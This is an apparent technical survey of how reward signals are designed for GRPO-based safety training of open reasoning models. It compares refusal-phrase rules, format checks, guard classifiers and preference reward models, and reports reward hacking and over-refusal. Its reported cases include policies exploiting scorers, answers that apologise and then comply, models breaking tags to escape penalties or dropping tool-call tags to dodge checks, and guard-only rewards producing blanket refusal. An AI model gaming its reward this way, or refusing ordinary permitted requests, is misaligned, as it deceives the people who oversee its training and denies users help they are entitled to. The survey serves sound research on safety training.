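# Reward design for GRPO-based safety training of open reasoning models

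## How GRPO turns a safety score into training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. For each prompt, the model writes several answers and a scorer gives each one a number. The algorithm then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. GRPO was first used for mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Open projects now also use it to make reasoning models safer, meaning less willing to help with harmful requests but still useful for everything else. Safety has no reference answers to check against, so each project has to decide how to score what the model writes.

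A reasoning model responds to a prompt with a reasoning trace, in which it works through the request step by step, and a final answer for the user. One sampled response, including both the trace and the answer, is called a rollout. The model being trained is called the "policy", while a set of safety rules in prose is called a "written policy". Safety training is part of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, in which developers train it to follow instructions, reason and decline some requests.

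Learning to reason seems to make a model less safe. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, with an ordinary chat model of the same architecture and size. On the deception questions of AttaQ, an adversarial test where 1 is the safest score, the reasoning model scored 0.35 and the chat model 0.91. A cleaner comparison uses a single model, Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. It scored 0.71 with the trace and 0.90 without.

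### From worked examples to rewards

The first remedy was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses, often from a stronger model, and train the policy to reproduce the responses token by token. Every token carries a training signal, so the method needs little data. But *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), which is about general reasoning, not safety, cites earlier findings that SFT helps mainly on tasks like those in the training set and generalises less well than reinforcement learning.

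Jia and colleagues found something similar in safety training. Fine-tuning on STAR-1, a set of about a thousand safe responses distilled from DeepSeek-R1, raised the DeepSeek-derived model's average AttaQ score by 0.39. The same data raised the score of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02, though Granite started from a higher score. SafeChain, another safety dataset, lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.73 to 0.49. A third dataset, R2D-R1, barely changed Qwen3-8B's safety but cut its accuracy on the AIME24 mathematics competition from 74 to 60 per cent.

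They then kept the STAR-1 prompts but replaced the fixed responses with rewards, training with REINFORCE++, an algorithm closely related to GRPO. The DeepSeek-derived model scored 0.78 on AttaQ and 0.66 on AIR-Bench, which tests refusals across 314 kinds of risk. SFT scored 0.76 and 0.59. The model's accuracy in mathematics and science stayed level or rose slightly. The result is weaker support for reinforcement learning than it first appears, because the margin over the best supervised run is modest and neither safety test penalises needless refusal.

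Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) measured needless refusal in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, using GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. With the same amount of compute, GRPO gave a better balance of safety and compliance than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Increasing the share of harmful prompts in the training mix made the GRPO model safer but more prone to refuse, and had little effect on the SFT models.

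*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence. On Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO left the average safety error at 24.9 per cent, slightly worse than the untrained model's 22.6 per cent, while ThinkSafe, a supervised method that uses the model's own safe responses, reached 5.1 per cent. One of the four benchmarks in the average accounted for all of GRPO's increase. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, GRPO did better than ThinkSafe, with 24.7 per cent against 29.5. Chen and colleagues were proposing a replacement for plain GRPO and had no special reason to tune it well, but their results are hard to reconcile with any claim that reinforcement learning is better by default. Reinforcement learning removes the need for example answers to copy, but its outcome depends on the reward.

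OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described an early industrial version of this approach. The company used supervised training on responses that reason over its safety rules, then reinforcement learning with a judge that had access to those rules. The paper gave little detail on the reinforcement learning stage, whose details "remain undisclosed" according to Kim and colleagues, so open projects had to design their own rewards.

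### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average score of several answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't need the second network.

A step begins with a batch of prompts. For each one the current policy samples G rollouts; *DeepSeekMath* used 64, while both Kim and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used 8. The scorer gives rollout *i* a reward R<sub>i</sub>, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

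$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose a harmful prompt yields eight rollouts, and the scorer scores two as safe (1) and six as unsafe (0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each safe rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each unsafe one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If six rollouts were scored safe and two unsafe, the advantages would be +0.58 and −1.73, because the rarer outcome always gets the advantage of larger magnitude.

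Adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the advantages. A scorer that is too harsh by the same amount on every answer to a prompt therefore does not affect training, but one that ranks a bad answer above a good one reverses the direction of training for that pair. If all eight rollouts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero, and they form a no-signal group.

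The advantage then applies to every token of the rollout, in both the trace and the answer. *InvThink* (2025), which trains models to think through possible harms before responding, computed the reward from the final response alone but updated the full sequence. Reasoning tokens therefore became more or less likely based on the answer's score, although the reasoning itself was not scored.

Next comes the update itself. Write ρ for the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Each token of rollout *i* then contributes

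$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

to the objective. GRPO adds up these terms over a rollout, divides the sum by the rollout's length in tokens, averages the results over the group, and adjusts the policy to make that average larger. The clip limits how far one batch can move the policy. With ε at 0.2, say, a token in one of the +1.73 rollouts adds nothing further to the objective once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and a token in a −0.58 rollout adds nothing further once its probability has fallen to 0.8 of the old value. The limit only matters when a project makes several updates on the same rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* made one, so ρ was exactly 1 at that moment and the clip had no effect.

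Dividing by length may also bias training towards short refusals. If a 200-token refusal and a 1,000-token careful reply have the same positive advantage, each token of the refusal gets five times as much weight as each token of the reply. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a mathematics project, used a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which weights every token equally by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group instead.

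The last term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it for each token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> and π<sub>ref</sub> are the probabilities of the token under the policy and the reference model. The expression is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting, and projects disagree widely about it: 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.001 for Kim and colleagues, 1.0 for Chen and colleagues. *Reasoning Curriculum* and another mathematics project, *AgentMath* (2025), dropped the penalty altogether to encourage exploration.

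That choice needs reconsidering for safety training. In mathematics training, the policy should move away from its starting point whenever it finds a better solution, and wrong answers reduce its reward. In safety training, the starting model responds badly to harmful prompts but mostly well to harmless ones. Chen and colleagues added an extra KL penalty on harmless prompts only. With the rest of their method in place, a Qwen3-8B model trained without the extra penalty refused 6.6 per cent of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.2 per cent when trained with it.

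### Prompts and the errors a scorer can make

The right reward for a refusal depends on the prompt. A harmful prompt asks for help doing damage, such as stealing wallets. A harmless prompt is an ordinary request. A borderline prompt is harmless but looks harmful, like a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Refusing a harmless or borderline prompt is over-refusal. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *DeShortcut-Align* that both supervised and reward-based safety training often produce near-perfect safety scores together with severe over-refusal. They attribute this partly to models learning to refuse on words such as "exploit" and "vulnerability", which are common in safety datasets and just as common in legitimate security work.

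Some requests fit none of these types well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, calls a prompt dual-use when the user's intent is unclear and the danger lies in the level of detail. Its example asks for the electrical specifications to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge at a distance, and a label on that prompt did not determine what a safe response would contain. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter wording that asked for the same information.

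The scorer can pass a harmful response as safe (a missed harm) or mark a harmless response as harmful (a false alarm). In the worked example, if one of the two rewarded rollouts was in fact harmful, all its tokens still receive +1.73, and training pushes towards it as hard as towards the safe one. If one of the six failures was in fact safe, its tokens receive −0.58. So when two of the eight rollouts pass, a missed harm pushes training in the wrong direction three times as hard as a false alarm does. When six of the eight pass, a false alarm pushes three times as hard as a missed harm.

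Automated safety scorers can overstate or understate harm. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) compared automated graders with the median harm rating from five people, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 1,361 responses from chat models. A search for refusal phrases, which counts anything short of an explicit refusal as harmful, overstated harm by 0.48 on average, mostly by flagging useless or incoherent replies. OpenAI's moderation service tended to understate harm. On responses that people rated at least somewhat harmful, its average error was 0.76, so it missed most of the harm. The responses contained no reasoning traces, so the exact figures may not hold for reasoning models, but a trace doesn't make either mistake less likely.

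Projects compute rewards using rules, trained scorers and LLM judges. A rule checks the text for features such as refusal phrases or, in a format check, reasoning inside the right tags. A trained scorer is trained on labelled examples and is either a guard classifier, which labels text safe or unsafe, or a reward model, which scores quality or safety. An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to grade the response, often against a written policy. Many projects combine these methods. For example, Kim and colleagues multiplied a format check by a moderation classifier's score for harmful prompts, and by a reward model's score for harmless prompts.

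### How projects measure the result

Five benchmarks recur in this literature. The first three test for harmful help and the last two for over-refusal.

- HarmBench, from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, covers 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone, and reports the share of attempts that elicit the behaviour.
- StrongREJECT, from Souly and colleagues, has 313 forbidden questions and scores how specific and convincing the harmful help is, with zero for a refusal.
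- WildJailbreak measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, many of them in disguises modelled on those of real users.
- XSTest, in its safe subset, measures how often a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.
- OR-Bench measures the same failing on a larger scale, with prompts that language models rewrote from harmful ones into harmless ones that still look toxic.

Papers that use the same benchmark may score it differently. Kim and colleagues scored HarmBench with its own classifier, under four kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues scored HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak with Llama Guard 3, a guard classifier from Meta, and XSTest with WildGuard, another guard classifier. Their "average safety error" combines the three harmful-response rates with the over-refusal rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under the older phrase-matching metrics, changing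 how many tokens the model may generate could shift attack success rates by up to 30 per cent. Figures from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, and comparisons within one paper are more reliable.

Mazeika and colleagues also warned against evaluating a method on the metric it optimised, because this invites gaming. The remedy is a separate reference judge that measures results and never gives rewards. Chen and colleagues took their training reward from one model, measured results with the two guard classifiers, and then had GPT-6 and human annotators also assess the Qwen3-8B results. The average error of their full method was 1.9 per cent according to the guard classifiers, 2.1 per cent according to GPT-6 and 1.9 per cent according to the human annotators. This agreement makes it less likely that the policy had only learned to exploit one scorer.

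Researchers who favour rules, trained scorers or LLM judges can all use the same algorithm, but they disagree about how to set the reward, R<sub>i</sub>. They differ on which of these signals a policy learns to exploit, raising the reward without improving the behaviour it should measure, and on whether a stronger judge would prevent this or only change how it happens. They also differ on how to keep a model helpful when refusing is the easiest way to look safe, and on how many incorrect scores training can tolerate before it goes wrong. Finally, they disagree about what the scorer should read. Jia and colleagues rewarded the trace and the answer together, while Kim and colleagues scored only the answer and left the reasoning to change as a result.

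## The case for rule-based refusal and format checks

The simplest safety scorer is a short program that searches an answer for refusal phrases and checks that the reasoning is inside the right tags. The idea comes from training models on mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward made of two rules. One compares the final answer, which the policy writes in a box so a program can find it, with the known solution. The other checks the format. DeepSeek did not use trained reward models at this stage because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning. The company's earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

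*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to safety. It treats safety as something a program can verify, because whether a prompt deserves a refusal and whether the answer gives one are both yes-or-no questions. On that view, a project needs only a label on each prompt, not worked examples of safe reasoning, a written policy or a trained safety scorer.

### How a phrase list becomes a reward

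The procedure has four steps.

1. The dataset labels each prompt harmful or harmless before training starts.
2. The policy writes a rollout, and a program cuts out the final answer.
3. The program searches the answer for phrases on a list, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". A match counts as a refusal, and no match counts as compliance.
4. The rollout earns 1 if the behaviour fits the label and 0 if it doesn't.

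Suppose a model generates eight responses to a request for help stealing wallets, and a rule checks each one for the phrase "I cannot". The three responses that contain it receive a reward of 1, and the other five receive 0. If the prompt were a programmer's question about killing a process, the rewards would be reversed. GRPO then computes advantages from these rewards as it would with any other scorer.

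The search takes almost no compute and needs no GPU. The same text always gets the same score, and a developer who notices an odd reward can find the phrase that caused it and edit the list. An LLM judge offers less control. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade every response, then used a second judge prompt to look for garbled text in those that passed a tag check. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on chat models, avoided GPT-4 as its standard judge because a closed model is expensive to query and may change.

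When a phrase list is used to detect refusals, all the judgement about what is harmful comes from the prompt labels. This is arguably the best argument for the method, because a project needs far fewer labels than scores. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained on about 3,000 labelled prompts with eight rollouts each, or 24,000 responses per pass through the data. People could check 3,000 labels by hand, but not a fresh set of 24,000 responses on every pass. The argument applies only where the label determines what the policy should do, so it fails for dual-use prompts.

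### Why format checks usually multiply

A format check makes sure the program can find the answer and the policy still produces a reasoning trace. Kim and colleagues required an opening and a closing reasoning tag in the right order, while *ThinkSafe* (2026) was stricter and required exactly one such pair.

DeepSeek added its format reward to its accuracy reward with equal weight. Most safety projects multiply the two instead, which suits GRPO because it compares each reward with the group average. Suppose a harmful prompt yields eight harmful answers, six with correct tags and two without. The safety score is 0 for all eight, so adding the format score gives six answers a reward of 1 and two a reward of 0. The six then have an advantage of +0.58, and training makes every token in them more likely. Multiplying gives all eight a reward of 0, so they form a no-signal group and correct formatting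 doesn't reinforce the harmful answers. In mathematics, adding the rewards can reinforce well-formatted wrong answers in the same way, but this does less damage.

Liu and colleagues multiply the safety score by the format score, as Kim and colleagues do, so a response earns safety credit only when its format is correct. *Safety Compliance* (2025), which trains Qwen3-8B with GRPO, and *ProGuard* (2025), which trains a guard classifier for images and text, also make safety credit depend on correct format. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), on training text safety classifiers, multiplies four scores, for format, label, length and the user's intent, and argues that requiring all of them at once prevents reward hacking. This claim is too strong, because multiplication stops a policy from earning reward from the easiest part alone but does not make any part harder to exploit.

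If a harmful answer scores −1, multiplying that score by 0 for a failed format check removes the penalty, so the policy can escape it by breaking its tags. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains models that search the web, avoids this by applying the check only to the positive part of the safety reward.

A drawback of multiplication is that a safe answer with a missing tag earns the same zero as a harmful one, so a policy that has not yet learned the format gets little guidance on safety. Kim and colleagues began with a light round of supervised fine-tuning, partly to teach the tags. *Paved with True Intents* gives partial credit for format, with a factor of 1 for a clean ending, 0.5 for a few stray characters, 0.1 for rambling and 0 for output that a program cannot parse.

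Most format checks don't examine what lies between the tags. The patterns that Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues published would both accept an empty trace. *GSPR* (2025), which used GRPO and rule-based rewards to train a guard model, reports occasional language switching and repetition when the reward covered only the outcome. Liu and colleagues added their second judge prompt to catch runaway repetition and gibberish, but this requires the model calls that rules were supposed to avoid. Some projects may not need a format reward. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, cites evidence that a well-designed prompt and an accuracy reward can teach the format without one, and warns that format rewards may lead to reward hacking.

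### Rewarding a supplied refusal phrase

*AlphaAlign* is the most direct test of a phrase list as a safety reward. Its prompt template has the policy assess the safety of the question inside one pair of tags and answer inside another. If the question is unsafe, the policy should respond with something like "Sorry, I can't comply" in a box. Because the template supplies the phrase the detector looks for, the detector is less likely to miss a refusal, but the policy also doesn't need to find its own way of declining.

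Write V<sub>f</sub> for the format check and V<sub>r</sub> for the refusal detector, each 1 or 0, and r<sub>f</sub> and r<sub>a</sub> for their weights. The safety reward is

$$R_s=\begin{cases} r_fV_f+r_aV_r & \text{for a harmful prompt}\\ r_fV_f-r_aV_r & \text{for a harmless prompt}\end{cases}$$

The format reward here is additive, so a well-formatted harmful answer still receives r<sub>f</sub>. A refusal adds r<sub>a</sub> to the reward on a harmful prompt and subtracts r<sub>a</sub> on a harmless one.

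On harmless prompts, a trained reward model rather than a rule provides a second reward, for helpfulness. The program normalises the model's scores within each group of answers, as GRPO does with rewards, then sets negative values and the scores of refusals to zero. If negative values were kept, a clumsy but willing answer could get a lower total reward than a refusal, and training would push the policy towards refusing.

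Zhang and colleagues trained with PPO, not GRPO. They used the chat models Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), which the template prompted to reason. They trained on 3,000 harmful prompts, 3,000 harmless ones and XSTest, and saw large gains in fewer than 200 steps. In the table below, WildGuardTest and PAIR measure how often disguised harmful requests succeed. CoCoNot measures how often the model correctly answers harmless questions that resemble ones it should decline, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

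| Model | WildGuardTest attacks succeeding (%) | PAIR attacks succeeding (%) | CoCoNot accuracy (%) | GSM8K change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 31.6 → 6.4 | 67.7 → 4.6 | 88.9 → 91.3 | +4.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.0 → 2.4 | 10.8 → 0.6 | 88.9 → 91.3 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.1 → 0.3 | 44.4 → 0.2 | 96.3 → 93.1 | +2.9 |

These results are strong for such a crude signal. Supervised training on refusals lowered CoCoNot accuracy to between 84 and 87 per cent for all three models, so the rule-based reward avoided much of the over-refusal that supervised training caused. But the results are more mixed than the paper's summary, which describes gains in mathematics and no loss of knowledge. Llama lost 8.3 points on GSM8K, and the larger Qwen model became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless questions.

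The attack figures may also overstate safety, because the rule that set the reward helped to measure the result. Zhang and colleagues ran their refusal detector on each response first and then Llama Guard 3, so an answer that apologised and then complied could have passed as safe.

Zhang and colleagues also trained AlphaAlign-Zero, which used only the safety reward and started from a Qwen2.5-3B model without instruction training. Its attack success rate and over-refusal both fell, which suggests that a rule can teach a model some ability to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts when the training data include harmless ones. In a separate test, removing the helpfulness reward from the full method hurt general ability. The version they recommend therefore needs no trained safety scorer, but it still uses a trained scorer for helpfulness.

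### Checking the stated reasoning as well

Rong and colleagues used GRPO itself and started from reasoning models, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking and its 8-billion-parameter sibling. These are vision-language models, which take images as well as text. An innocent picture and an innocent question can add up to a harmful request, so *SafeGRPO* has the policy label the image, the text and the combination as safe or unsafe inside its reasoning trace. It should then refuse if the combination is unsafe and help if it is safe. The reward is

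$$R=F\times(0.5\,T+0.5\,B)$$

where F is the format check, T scores the tags and B scores the behaviour. If the combined tag is wrong, T is 0. If it is right, T is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two tags that is correct. B is 1 only when the combined tag is right and the answer refuses or helps as it should. The program detects refusals by keywords such as "sorry", "cannot", "unsafe" and "not allowed".

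For a request that is unsafe only in combination, a well-formatted rollout that gets every tag right and refuses earns 1. One that mislabels the text but refuses earns 0.875, and one that gets every tag right but answers anyway earns 0.5. A rollout that labels the combination safe and then refuses earns 0, even though refusing was correct, so the refusal keyword earns no reward unless the policy has also identified the danger.

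The reference labels for the tags come from the SafeTag-VL-3K dataset. Rong and colleagues drew image-text pairs from two existing safety datasets and turned 300 written prompts into pictures of text. GPT-5 rated the safety of the image, the text and the combination from 0 to 10, and gave its confidence in each rating. They labelled ratings of 0 to 3 unsafe and 7 to 10 safe, and discarded anything rated in between or with confidence below 7. This filter makes the rule more reliable by removing the ambiguous requests for which refusal is hardest to judge. Volunteers who checked a sample largely agreed with the labels, though the paper gives no agreement rate.

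On the 8-billion-parameter model, the average safety score against attacks rose from 89.3 to 99.0 out of 100. Over-refusal on MOSSBench, a set of harmless image questions that can look risky, fell from 21 to 20 per cent, whereas two supervised methods raised it to 64 and 95 per cent. Average performance on five general benchmarks rose from 78.0 to 78.8. GPT-4o-mini judged safety and refusals, so the measurement was more independent than in *AlphaAlign*. However, its instructions for MOSSBench were to count phrases such as "I'm sorry" as signs of refusal, much as the training reward had.

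An ablation compared a model trained with the full reward to models retrained with only the tag reward or only the behaviour reward. Removing either part lowered the scores on every safety benchmark, so both help with safety. The ablation does not show which part limited over-refusal. It also does not show what the keyword rule would achieve alone, because the behaviour reward still depends on the combined tag. Text-only projects can use the same design with one tag for the request, but they may not get the gain that came from separate image and text tags.

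### What a phrase list misses

In mathematics, developers want a correct number in the box, whereas a refusal phrase is only something that safe answers often contain. There are several ways a response can include such a phrase and still be unsafe, or be safe without one.

Some refusals use no standard phrase. In OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), the "rules" are statements about a response that a language model checks. The paper includes three models' replies to a user asking about suicide. All three express concern and point to help, but one opens with "It sounds like", one with "I'm sorry" and one with "I'm really sorry". Only "I'm sorry" matches Zhang and colleagues' list, so their detector would probably reward that reply and fail the other two.

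The opposite error occurs when an answer contains a refusal phrase but helps anyway. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) quotes a reply about bed bugs in which the model says it can't give specific pest-control advice, then offers general information. If the request were harmful and the help real, a phrase check would give a harmful answer the full reward. On harmless prompts, the check penalises good answers that happen to contain a listed phrase. Zhang and colleagues' list includes "I am not", which also occurs in "I am not sure which version you have". The list *SafeSteer* (2026) uses for evaluation includes "illegal" and "not recommended", so ordinary legal or medical advice can count as a refusal.

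Checking only the start of an answer for refusal phrases is of limited help. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias tests, reports a hand check of 67 responses flagged by a phrase filter, of which 63 were real refusals. All 54 responses that opened with the phrase were refusals. In the other 13, the phrase appeared later, and four of these were substantive answers. Restricting the filter to openings would have removed those four errors but missed nine real refusals. It would also still misclassify answers from a policy that learns to apologise before complying.

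A safe answer may also help without refusing. The data that Kim and colleagues used for their supervised stage includes a harmful prompt about how to beat up someone bigger and stronger, and the reply begins to discuss what to do in such a conflict. If the reply goes on to advise walking away, a phrase list gives it the same score as fighting tips.

A phrase list's measured error rate depends on what it is used to judge. *JailbreakBench* tested one on whether 300 responses were harmful, and it agreed with the majority of three experts on only 56 per cent. It labelled 64.2 per cent of the harmless responses harmful and missed 9.1 per cent of the harmful ones. Llama-3-70B, used as a judge, agreed with the experts on 90.7 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rules, because 100 of the examples were harmless ones from XSTest, where a normal answer contains no refusal phrase. A reward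 that uses the prompt's label would not count such an answer as a failure. The missed harmful responses are more worrying, because they would earn full reward.

Rules do better when they only have to detect whether the model refused. Joad and colleagues had three people label responses to XSTest. When all three agreed, phrase matching gave the same label 90.0 per cent of the time, and the guard classifier WildGuard did so 96.3 per cent of the time. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) found that phrase matching caught most refusals of borderline prompts but differed slightly from human labels on harmful prompts. It switched to WildGuard for its main safety results.

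Better detectors don't have to use much compute. In *DDOR* (2026), a guard classifier with only 0.6 billion parameters made six errors on 400 responses, all of them non-refusals that it labeled as refusals. This weakens the argument that rules are preferable because they use less compute, but not the argument that they are easier to inspect. Models are also not always better detectors than rules. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) added a small LLM judge to its phrase list to catch evasive non-answers. Human annotators found a substantive answer in 136 of 500 responses that the judge had called refusals, and a separate rule-based screen agreed closely with the annotators.

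All these rates come from models that had not been trained against the detector. Such training favours answers that the rule wrongly rewards. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models that use software tools, penalised the model for including the tool-call tag in its response to a malicious prompt. With that penalty alone, the model could still try to call tools by leaving out the tag. The project then also required a clear rejection in the final response.

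## The case for guard classifiers and learned reward models

Phrase lists fail because they match wording, whereas harm depends on an answer's content. A trained scorer reads the prompt and the whole answer, so it can penalise an answer that opens with an apology but still gives the instructions, and reward one that discourages a user from fighting without refusing. Many trained scorers also output a number instead of a yes or no, so a vague harmful answer can lose less reward than a detailed one.

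Guard classifiers are also convenient, because someone else has already collected the labels and the scorer is small enough to run on every rollout. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard classifiers with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, downloadable under a permissive licence. The team trained them on about 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, including responses with reasoning traces. To keep the guards from relying on single words, the team paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake".

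The usual measure of a guard is its F1 score, which is high only if the guard catches most harmful responses and most of the responses it flags are harmful. Across seven English test sets, the smallest Qwen3Guard averaged 82.0 out of 100, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, and 70.7 for Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion. Qwen3Guard's average is slightly inflated because its team could choose the better of two settings for each test. But on the test closest to what a safety project would need to score, which uses the traces and answers of reasoning models, the smallest Qwen3Guard scored at least 83 under either setting, compared with 72.0 for Llama Guard 3 and 71.4 for WildGuard.

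Qwen3Guard also labels refusals. On XSTest, the 4-billion-parameter version identified 98.9 per cent of refusals, and its refusal labels were correct 90.7 per cent of the time. On WildGuardTest, they were correct 83.3 per cent of the time. *DDOR* also found that other answers were mislabelled as refusals. A reward that uses these labels to penalise refusals would therefore sometimes penalise a useful answer.

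### Learning from labels and learning from preferences

Guard classifiers learn to recognize safe responses from labeled examples. Preference reward models learn which of two answers people, or another model, would prefer. DeepSeek had kept trained scorers out of its earlier mathematics training, but it trained one of each kind for R1 because it had no rule that could check whether an answer was harmless or helpful.

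*DeepSeek-R1* describes a safety dataset of 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The safety reward model learned from one response at a time, as a guard does. For helpfulness, DeepSeek built 66,000 pairs of answers. Its V3 model compared each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer long ones.

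The standard loss for training on pairs is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, y<sub>w</sub> is the preferred answer, y<sub>l</sub> is the other one, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters. If the model added 5 to every answer to one prompt, the loss would not change, so a score of 3 has no fixed meaning and no particular score marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. This suits GRPO, which subtracts the group's average anyway.

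A preference model's lack of a boundary between safe and harmful answers does more damage when every answer in a group is harmful. A guard that outputs only labels gives all eight answers in such a group a reward of 0, so the group provides no training signal. A preference model still ranks them, so the least bad answer gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely. Chen and colleagues raise this problem and add safe reference answers to training partly because of it.

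The second stage of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and included 12,000 questions about harmlessness. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards from its trained scorers only in the last 400 steps, because longer training with them risked reward hacking. It documented this for the helpfulness model, whose reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. R1 is a precedent for training a dedicated safety scorer, but it is weak evidence that one makes a model very safe, since DeepSeek rated the finished model's safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o.

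### From a guard's label to a reward

The simplest way to turn a guard's label into a reward is to give 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. A project can instead use the probability that the guard assigns to the safe label, which gives a graded reward. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context, and a project must decide whether to count it as safe or unsafe.

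The Qwen team tested two rewards on Qwen3-4B, using the 4-billion-parameter guard. The guard-only reward is 1 if the guard labels both the trace and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise, with controversial content counted as unsafe. The hybrid reward adds WorldPM, a preference model that scores helpfulness:

$$R=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\ \text{WorldPM}) & \text{if the trace or answer is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\ \text{WorldPM}) & \text{if the answer is a refusal}\\ \text{WorldPM} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

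An unsafe response can't score above −10, however helpful it is, and a refusal can't score above −5. All the training prompts were harmful, so the hybrid reward favours safe responses that still help the user. The team trained with GSPO, which is closely related to GRPO but applies the probability ratio to whole responses instead of single tokens. Before training, they removed prompts for which eight sampled responses were all safe or all unsafe. This left 13,700 training samples for the model's reasoning mode, and the results below are for that mode.

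| Reward | Safe, Qwen3-235B as judge (%) | Safe, WildGuard (%) | Refusals (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | AIME25 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 55.9 |
| Guard only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 53.1 |
| Hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 51.2 |

The guard-only policy became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything. The hybrid policy is better evidence for trained scorers, since it became much safer without refusing more often. Its general answers also improved on Arena-Hard, though it lost 4.7 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The team deliberately avoided measuring safety with Qwen3Guard and used two other judges. Training removed 94 per cent of the unsafe responses as measured by WildGuard, but 70 per cent as measured by Qwen3-235B, a large general model. The lower figure is more trustworthy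 because WildGuard is the same kind of scorer as the one that gave the rewards, and the two may miss some of the same harms.

Training with a guard-only reward does not always lead to refusal. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), which trains models to keep their answers away from a guard's decision boundary, tried removing its helpfulness reward model. The smallest model came to refuse almost everything, but the larger ones still improved according to an LLM judge.

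*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a game in which one model plays both an attacker, which rewrites requests to get past the model's defences, and a defender, which answers them. A scorer such as WildGuard or Qwen3Guard labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. A third term rewards or penalises format. Fixed prompt labels can't replace the guard here because the attacker writes the requests during training.

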